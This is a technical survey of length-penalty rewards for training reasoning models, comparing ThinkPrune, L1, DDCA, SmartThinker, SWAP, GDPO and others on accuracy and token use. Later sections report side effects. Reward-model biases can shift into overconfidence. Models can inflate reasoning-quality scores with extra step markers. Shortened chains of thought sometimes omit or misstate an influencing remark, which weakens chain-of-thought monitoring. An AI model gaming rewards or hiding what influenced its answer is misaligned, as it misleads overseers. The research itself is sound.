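In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a cut-off instead of a formula. A response earns a reward of 1 if the correct answer appears within the token limit and 0 otherwise, and the prompt includes the limit. They trained the model with a limit of 4,000 tokens, then 3,000, then 2,000. Each stage started from the version of the model that gave the shortest answers while keeping at least 90% of its original accuracy on older AIME problems. The table gives results after all three stages, with averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

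| Model | Average tokens | Average accuracy | Accuracy, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% | 29.4% → 27.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% | 40.3% → 36.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% | 78.8% → 72.5% |

Only the distilled model became more accurate on average. It was also the only one that had not already been through reinforcement learning, so its gain probably came from the reinforcement learning and not from the shorter responses. (DeepScaleR is the same distilled model after reinforcement learning.) DeepScaleR scored 63.2% when the limit was tightened in stages and 61.7% when the limit was 2,000 tokens from the start, with responses of about the same length. Tightening the limit in stages didn't help QwQ-32B.

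Phrases of hesitation became much rarer in the distilled model's shortened responses, self-checks became slightly rarer, and calculation took up a larger share of the text. The model could still write at length when nothing cut it off, averaging 5,631 tokens on the AIME, almost three times its final training limit.

A hard limit gives a sound solution nothing if it runs slightly over. The *DAPO* team thought that this could confuse a model about whether its reasoning was valid, so it made the penalty gradual:

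- up to 16,384 tokens: 0
- from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens: (16,384 − L) ÷ 4,096
- above 20,480 tokens: −1

Training adds the graded length penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is penalized 0.5, so it receives a total reward of 0.5. Adding the penalty raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 38% to 41%. Responses under 16,384 tokens receive no length penalty, even if they are padded, so the design does more to stabilize training than to shorten responses.

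### A length target in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. Each training prompt ends with an instruction to think for n tokens, where n is a random number between 100 and 4,000. The reward for their L1-Exact model is

R = c − 0.0003 × |n − L|

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. A correct answer that misses it by more than about 3,300 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

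They then trained L1-Exact further to produce L1-Max, which treats n as a ceiling:

R = c × clip(α(n − L) + 0.5, 0, 1)

If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.5 at the ceiling, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter, and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. Wrong answers get 0 at any length, so a model can no longer increase its reward by giving up accuracy to meet the target.

Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1-Exact and L1-Max with a version of the same starting model trained with the same 4,000-token cap but no length control. L1-Exact was about 1 point less accurate, mainly because it scored lower on the AIME, and L1-Max was equally accurate. L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four mathematics benchmarks using about 720 tokens per response, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size averaged 41.0% using about 750.

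The loss of accuracy is greater when the comparison model has no length limit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested L1 versions of the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on five mathematics benchmarks. The L1 versions used about 3,260 tokens, compared with 8,283 for the unrestricted model, and average accuracy fell from 64.2% to 59.0%.

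Developers have also used these rewards in a full-scale training pipeline. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training the model for about 300 steps with the exact version and then about 100 with the ceiling version, using targets of up to 16,384 tokens.

### Why simple penalties fail

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, blame the failures of linear penalties on two faults. They call one the dilution of the length baseline. If p is the share of correct responses in a group and wrong ones earn 0, a correct response's advantage, before any division, is

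A = (1 − p) − γ(L − p × average correct length)

The formula compares the length of each correct response with only a fraction of the average correct length. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, with 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Their average is 2,000 tokens, but the baseline is a quarter of that, 500, so even the shorter response counts as too long.

| Correct answer | No penalty | Diluted baseline | True average as baseline |
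|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | +0.75 | +0.65 | +0.95 |
| 3,000 tokens | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.55 |

Dilution weakens the push towards correct answers in general, but the difference between the short and the long one is 0.4 with either baseline.

A fixed γ also can't adjust to the difficulty of each question. If a hard problem takes thousands of tokens to solve, the penalty may cancel most of the reward for solving it. A γ small enough to avoid this may be too weak to remove padding from easy answers.

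Their remedy, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates one advantage for correctness and another for length, then subtracts the second from the first. The length advantage compares a correct answer only with other correct answers, on the same σ scale that Arora and Zanette use. DDCA multiplies this advantage by p, so length has an eighth of its full weight on a question that the model solves one time in eight. The table shows accuracy and average tokens for the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model.

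| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% / 1,683 | 85.0% / 4,662 | 21.9% / 12,158 |
| No length penalty | 85.1% / 1,921 | 86.1% / 4,166 | 25.0% / 11,202 |
| Linear penalty | 76.1% / 421 | 84.3% / 3,069 | 23.3% / 10,160 |
| DDCA | 85.0% / 1,211 | 86.2% / 3,248 | 26.5% / 9,616 |

Across four benchmarks (these three and the 2023 AMC), DDCA used 19% fewer tokens than training without a penalty, and accuracy was 68.5% compared with 68.1%. For DeepScaleR, it used 26% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.2%.

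With the linear penalty, accuracy dropped most on GSM8K, the easiest test, where it was 9 points lower than without a penalty. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a fixed penalty is too weak on easy problems. The division that Arora and Zanette warn about is a likelier explanation, since nearly every response to an easy question is correct. The run with the linear penalty used GRPO, which includes this division, while the unpenalised run and DDCA used RLOO, which doesn't.

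When Peng and colleagues removed the difficulty adjustment from DDCA, accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, which supports their point about hard problems. Putting wrong answers back into the length baseline hardly changed accuracy but made responses longer, from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens on MATH-500, even though, under the dilution argument, correct answers should have been penalized too heavily.

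Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* for improving the optimisation rather than the length penalty. The Nvidia team kept the crudest penalty, cutting off long responses, and changed the optimisation, for example by normalising rewards over the whole batch rather than within each group. They report over 70% shorter output and higher accuracy than all earlier methods. Like Arora and Zanette, who warned of the same problem, they trace lost accuracy to how the algorithm processes the reward.

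### Adapting the penalty to the question

DDCA adjusts for difficulty through the share of correct answers. So does the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), one of the methods in Nohara and colleagues' comparison:

R = c − βL × max(p, 1/G)

where G is the number of responses in the group. With β = 0.0001, a 4,000-token response loses 0.36 on a question that the model solves 90% of the time and 0.04 on one that it solves 10% of the time.

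Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, estimate the best length for each question. They assume that the lengths of all responses, and of the correct ones alone, follow bell curves, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. If correct responses vary less in length than responses overall, the chance of being correct is highest at

(s₁²μ₂ − s₂²μ₁) ÷ (s₁² − s₂²)

Suppose all responses average 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and the correct ones average 4,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500. The best length is then about 2,700 tokens. If the correct ones averaged 6,000 instead, it would be about 7,300. Only correct answers longer than the best length lose reward, in proportion to the excess. These estimates are rough because each group has only eight responses and bell curves only approximate the real distribution of lengths.

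SmartThinker also sets the strength of the penalty separately for each group. Under a fixed penalty, a long correct answer can score below the group's average. For example, a group might contain six correct answers of 1,000 tokens, one correct answer of 3,000 and one wrong answer. With γ = 0.0002, the long correct answer gets a reward of 0.4 against an average of 0.65, so training would make it less likely. SmartThinker instead chooses the strength that gives the longest penalised answer an advantage of zero. As a result, it puts no pressure on length when every response is correct, even though the model needs long reasoning least on those questions.

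SmartThinker shortened the 7-billion-parameter distilled model's responses from 8,463 tokens to 5,382 across MATH-500, the 2023 AMC and the 2025 AIME, and raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 74.5%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses fell from 9,980 tokens to 5,169, and its accuracy rose from 60.7% to 61.9%. With a fixed penalty strength, its responses shrank further, to 3,644 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 57.5%. For the newer Qwen3-4B-Thinking, responses fell from 13,040 tokens to 7,747 and accuracy rose from 88.5% to 89.0%. The most striking gain, the 7-billion-parameter model's rise from 35.0% to 40.8% on the AIME, amounts to seven more correct responses out of 120. All these gains are measured against the original models, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reinforcement learning.

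### Penalising only low-value steps

A length penalty on the whole response discourages the decisive step of a solution as much as the padding around it. Step-wise Adaptive Penalization (SWAP), a method by Li and colleagues, divides the chain of thought into steps of about 350 tokens and measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after each step. A step's gain is how much it raises this probability, so a step that repeats earlier work has a gain near zero.

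The target length is the median length of the correct responses in the group. A longer correct response receives a total penalty of

P = (L − target) ÷ target

which the method divides among the steps in proportion to e^(−gain/τ), where τ controls how strongly gains matter. Suppose a response has three steps and 1,050 tokens, and the target is 700, so P is 0.5. If only the middle step has a gain, of 1, and τ is also 1, that step loses 0.08 and the others 0.21 each. Steps also earn a reward for raising the probability of the correct answer above its previous maximum.

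The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Penalty on the whole response, no step rewards | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Step rewards, penalty spread evenly | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

SWAP used 64% fewer tokens than the original model and scored 5.7 points higher, but 4.8 of those points came from training without any length penalty. Targeting the penalty at low-value steps used a quarter fewer tokens than spreading it evenly, with the same average accuracy. On the 2025 AIME alone, the even penalty did better, 25.4% to 23.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, SWAP cut tokens from 8,283 to 4,072 and raised accuracy from 64.2% to 66.8%.

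Checking a correct calculation barely changes the probability of the right answer, so the measure of value gives the check a low score, even though the same habit might catch an error in another problem. Li and colleagues found that giving the step signal too much weight reduced accuracy most on the hardest problems.

### Waiting until the model is accurate

Some developers hold the penalty back early in training. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two examples. The Light-R1 project limits the reward for short correct answers to prevent an early collapse in length, and Su and Cardie adjust the strength of the penalty as the model's accuracy changes.

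The first version of Nohara and colleagues' study seemed to support delaying the length penalty until a model has learned to reason. Every increase in the penalty lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no prior training in long reasoning. The distilled R1 model, which already had that training, did best with a moderate penalty. The researchers suggested that a model needs long, exploratory responses while it is learning to reason. The revised version weakens this case because it uses Qwen3-1.7B-Base only for preliminary tests, and another base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored higher on the 2024 AIME with a penalty than without one. Delaying the penalty may still be sensible, but these results don't show that a base model always needs the delay.

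### When responses are too short or too long

The same study gives the closest look at how models lose accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained models with Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP, and DRPO, varying the strength of each. DRPO gives short correct answers more weight than long correct ones but never discourages a correct answer. They then sampled 16 or 64 responses per problem and checked whether the most common answer was correct and how many responses differed from it.

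When a model reasons for too long, its accuracy falls mainly because its answers vary more between attempts, while the most common answer stays as reliable as before. When it reasons too briefly, its answers also vary more, but the most common answer is wrong more often too. If the correct answer to a problem is 42, a model that reasons too briefly might give 40 in four of ten attempts, 42 in three and other numbers in three. Taking the most common answer can correct the errors of a model that reasons for too long, but here it would give 40.

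Nohara and colleagues attribute the failure of short responses to underthinking, meaning too few reasoning steps to reach the answer reliably. A lack of training doesn't explain the failure. When they gave every run the same computing time, the strongly penalised models generated responses faster and so completed more training steps, but still did worse.

They also tried a method that samples sixteen responses and trains only on the eight shortest. Its developers had reported shorter output, but in these tests responses grew longer than with no length control. They think this is probably because discarding long responses also discards the long wrong answers, so the model never learns to avoid them.

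### Beyond mathematics

Hu and colleagues trained SmartThinker only on mathematics, then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on two sets of programming problems. Each cell gives the average number of tokens, followed by accuracy.

| Test | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1,686 → 994; 46.0% → 46.5% | 2,978 → 2,167; 80.8% → 81.1% |
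| LiveCodeBench | 10,668 → 7,658; 24.2% → 25.4% | 12,388 → 9,376; 68.1% → 68.4% |
| HumanEval | 4,740 → 3,099; 68.9% → 69.5% | 4,507 → 3,158; 95.7% → 96.5% |

The savings of 24% to 41% carried over without a loss of accuracy. The accuracy gains are too small to mean much, and tests like these would not detect side effects such as overconfidence.

L1 controlled length less precisely outside mathematics. Its average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics, but 20–40% off on MMLU, GPQA's science questions and the law-school admission test. Accuracy on GPQA and the law test rose with the number of tokens allowed, as it had in mathematics, so a tight limit would lower it there too. The relationship was weaker on MMLU, probably because extra reasoning adds little when a question mainly tests knowledge.

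All these tasks have short answers or code that a program can check. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) covers a task closer to ordinary writing, Flawed Fictions, in which the model reads a story and makes a yes-or-no judgement about it. The paper reports that a linear length penalty made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model both more accurate and more concise on this task. The researchers expect length penalties to be harder to balance in long-form writing, where the length of the text is part of what the user wants.

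## When correcting one failure worsens another

A length penalty can make a model less truthful even when token counts and mathematics scores show no harm. Rewards for abstaining can cause over-refusal, rewards for precision can produce answers with little content, and training a model not to invent tools erased almost half of its gain in using real ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes one way a correction can have such side effects, in which it removes one unwanted preference from the reward and training exploits another instead.

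### A length penalty and overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general requests. The reward was

R = reward model's score − λ × tokens ÷ 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the models on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on TriviaQA, where the models wrote their own answers and stated how likely each was to be right. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

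| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty left the TriviaQA results almost unchanged, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the decline. The effect is clear only at λ = 8, and its size is uncertain because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at that setting is 29% to 52%. A separate test of sycophancy, in which a user objects to the model's answer, showed no significant change.

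Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence. However, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points mostly because accuracy fell, and rising confidence accounts for only 4 of those 19 points. They did not count refusals, which would also lower accuracy, or check directly whether the reward model favoured confident wording in the trained models' responses.

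The model was not a reasoning model. It wrote about 200 tokens per response, and its reward came from a learned model. The result may not carry over to training on mathematics, because a rule that only compares final answers does not reward confident wording. It is more relevant to stages that use reward models, such as the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training.

### How the pressure moves

Hedging makes an answer longer, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. All five models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated bluntly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it dropped by 22.6% on average. A length penalty with λ = 8 deducts a further 0.8 points of reward for a ten-token hedge.

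The general mechanism is easiest to see in the simplified setting that Lamparth and colleagues use for their proofs. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the features of the starting policy's responses follow bell curves. Training then shifts the average of each feature by

(its variance × its weight + its covariance with each other feature × that feature's weight) ÷ β

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose the reward gives length and confidence a weight of 1 each, the variances and β are also 1, and the covariance is −0.5 because longer responses hedge more. Both features rise by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Now take length out of the reward. Length falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1, twice as much as before, although its own weight never changed. The preference for length had been holding confidence down.

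The covariance in this formula describes the policy's own responses. If it were 0, confidence would have risen by 1 with or without the correction. If it were +0.5, the correction would have reduced the rise from 1.5 to 1. Neither the original nor the corrected reward changes across the three cases, so each would give any fixed set of responses the same scores in every case.

Lamparth and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They sort corrections by their effect on the trained policy:

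| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

They then construct four starting policies for which the same correction leads, respectively, to success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. Every score computed on the fixed test set is the same in all four cases, even a score that uses the true quality of each response. Such scores therefore cannot be used to determine whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere.

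Fixed tests can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others (2025) in which the benchmark accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the performance of policies trained with them. A second theorem shows that comparing the policies trained with and without the correction is enough to identify the outcome. This result follows almost directly from the definitions and assumes that someone can measure true quality and list the unwanted features.

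### Thirty corrections and a better test

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. For five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the review's own re-tests. One of those two, Fein and colleagues' method, improved results for four of five reward models. Another twelve produced better policies, but their developers measured too few other features to rule out that the bias had moved to a different one. For the remaining thirteen, the effect on quality was either not measured or not isolated. Nobody had measured the trained policy's confidence. The review shows that evidence is missing, and many of these methods may work as intended.

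The other re-test shows that a correction can succeed on its own measure but fail in use. The method fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across all responses pooled, this cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy's responses are compared only with others to the same prompt, and there the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The accuracy of the GSM8K solutions selected by one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

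Lamparth and colleagues recommend the following tests:

1. Train a policy briefly on the reward with and without the correction, or let each version pick the best of many responses, and compare the outputs.
2. Measure quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria, and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report how the correction changes the spread of the scores. Halving the spread acts like doubling the KL penalty, and ranking accuracy cannot reveal it.
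4. Repeat the test with starting models from at least two different families.
5. If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them helps, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful.

Passing all of this rules out substitution only among the features that someone measured.

### Does longer thinking reduce factual errors?

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, found little sign that longer thinking improves truthfulness in reasoning models, even if a length penalty harms it. They gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without search tools and varied how long the models thought. Accuracy mostly stayed flat once a model had enough room to finish its reasoning. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by over 15 percentage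 points for GPT-5 mini as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens, and by 25 points for the open model gpt-oss-20b. It fell for two models, by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and 12 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

Both changes came mainly from whether the models answered or abstained. At high effort, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Of the questions Grok-3 mini stopped answering incorrectly, it abstained on 93% and answered the rest correctly. Zhao and colleagues explain that accuracy stayed flat because thinking cannot supply an arbitrary fact that the model never stored.

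They also describe confirmation bias. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b began with "maybe in 2005", invented support for that date, and ended up fairly confident in it. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. They interpret this as the wrong answer appearing earlier, but the high-effort traces were over eight times as long, so it probably appeared after more tokens.

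Newer evidence on unanswerable questions is consistent with this. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), when models answered directly, they recognised that a question had no determinate answer in 77.1% of trials, compared with 62.1% when the prompt asked for the most deliberation. The same instructions made almost no difference on ordinary control questions.

All these experiments changed a setting or a prompt, not the model's weights, so they cannot show what training with a length penalty would do. Shorter thinking might even reduce factual errors in a reasoning model, because the model would have less room to generate justifications for an unsupported answer.

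### Do models write more when they are unsure?

*U-Space* (2026) confirms Fatemi and colleagues' finding that wrong answers tend to be longer. The median reasoning trace for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for correct answers, depending on the benchmark, but the two length distributions overlapped a great deal.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning does not create this link between length and correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used length to predict which MATH-500 answers were right and got an average AUROC of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for others. AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on other benchmarks. The link also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted responses to MATH-500 by length and found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93% and fell to 44% in the longest tenth. For QwQ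 and Qwen3, accuracy hardly varied with length.

The doubts that models express in writing are less useful. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), an analysis of 15,282 traces, found that training models to think made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgements often failed to predict whether the answer was right. The doubt has usually gone by the end of the chain anyway. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) interrupted chains at several points and sampled answers, which converged in much the same way whether the final answer was right or wrong.

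Response length therefore gives some information about uncertainty that the final answer may lack. A penalty that shortens every response could remove this sign of uncertainty without making the answers more reliable, though none of these papers tested whether it does.

### Shorter reasoning and oversight

People also read chains of thought to learn how a model decides, and a shorter chain might leave out the reason. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on competition mathematics with three kinds of length pressure. Two were ThinkPrune's cut-off and L1's target in the prompt. The third, a group length penalty, adds a bonus in proportion to

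0.5 − (L − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

where the shortest and longest responses come from the same group. Wrong answers can lose reward this way but never gain it.

To measure faithfulness, they asked other models to predict the trained model's answer to a related question, with and without its chain of thought on the original one. The score is

(accuracy with the chain − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

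The score is the share of a predictor's error that the reasoning chain removes, so a chain that raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 33%. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. For Olmo3-7B, L1 training shortened the chains by about 70% and lowered the score from 38% to around 21%. But the group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's chains by 65% and raised its score from 30% to 33%, so short chains can be just as informative as long ones.

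Most of the loss came from less consistent answers. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level. After training, with L1's middle budget, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for these patients and in about half of the samples for prediabetic patients, though its reasoning chains still listed glucose as the main factor. No explanation could make such answers predictable. Nohara and colleagues also found that answers varied more when a strong penalty made reasoning too brief.

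Lewis-Lim and colleagues then tested whether a monitor that reads only the chain can detect when something improper has influenced the answer. Signs of a user's political views or preferences remained about as easy to detect, even in chains up to 70% shorter. Misleading remarks in medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour option A, became harder to detect at L1's smallest budget, where the detection score for Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62 (1 is perfect). In some chains the model omitted the remark, and in others it cited the colleagues as agreeing with its own diagnosis.

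The 15 settings come from only nine trained models, because L1 appears three times with different budgets. The baselines are the original models, so part of the change may come from further training on mathematics rather than from the length pressure.

### Combining the rewards

One way to keep the correction of one failure from worsening another is to reward all the goals at once. The simplest method adds the rewards together, but GRPO can then give a response no more credit for meeting two goals than for meeting one. In a group of two where the other response meets neither goal, the advantage is +0.71 in both cases. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, so meeting one goal gives +0.71 and meeting two gives +1.41. (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by G − 1, where G is the group size.) It then normalises over the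 whole batch to keep the updates from growing with the number of rewards.

The Nvidia team gave one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, so a short wrong answer earned as much as a long correct one. A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write shorter responses within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter version, cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Gating, which awarded the length point only if the answer was correct, worked better. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on the AIME.

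| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length point | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length point | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length point | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length point | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Gating recovered accuracy but led to more long responses. The experiments did not include a run without any length reward, so the gain over the original model may come from the extra training.

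On programming problems, Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without crashing, whether or not it solves the problem. With GDPO, the share of faulty programs on the CodeContests benchmark fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of test cases passed also fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. With GRPO, the share of test cases passed rose on three of the four.

Other designs use the same two tools. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) weights format, correctness and brevity, and pays for brevity only when the answer is correct. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) changes the sign of the length term from question to question:

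R = c + d × L ÷ (maximum length)

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and d is +1 if long responses do better on that question, −1 if short ones do, and 0 if they tie. The paper describes correctness as the main term, but when d is +1, a wrong answer that uses the full length earns 1, about as much as a very short correct one.

Consistency can also conflict with correctness. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, cut a model's chain of thought at three points and had three other models finish it from each point. The reward counts how many of the nine continuations reach the original answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four reasoning benchmarks. The last column shows how often the model credited a hint that changed its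 answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Credits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Correctness reward | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Agreement reward | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| Agreement reward, then fine-tuning on answers | 53.0% | 68.4% |

Training on the sum of the two rewards gave worse results on both measures than no training. Sivakumaran and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between two equally weighted goals. But in their formula, agreement was worth up to 9 points and a correct answer only 3, so a different weighting might have done better. Their own method, in the last row, trains for agreement first and then teaches correctness by fine-tuning on the answer tokens alone. It also shortened the chains by about 3% on average. They did not measure factual errors.

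Rewards that include factuality have had the same problem. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Wu and others that used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. When relevance was given more weight, responses became shorter and the factuality and completeness scores fell. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* combines its factual rewards with a general quality score, a penalty for broken formatting and a length penalty that grows gradually to −1. None of these added terms measures whether the answer follows from the chain of thought. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (2025) includes such a term alongside correctness, but it scores reasoning quality partly by counting step markers and mathematical symbols, which a model can add without reasoning better.

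None of these experiments measured factual errors, agreement between reasoning and answer, and length all in the same training runs. Nie and colleagues came closest with FaithRL, recording how many answers and reasoning sentences the source text supported and how much the model wrote. But an answer may not follow from the reasoning even when the source text supports every sentence in that reasoning.
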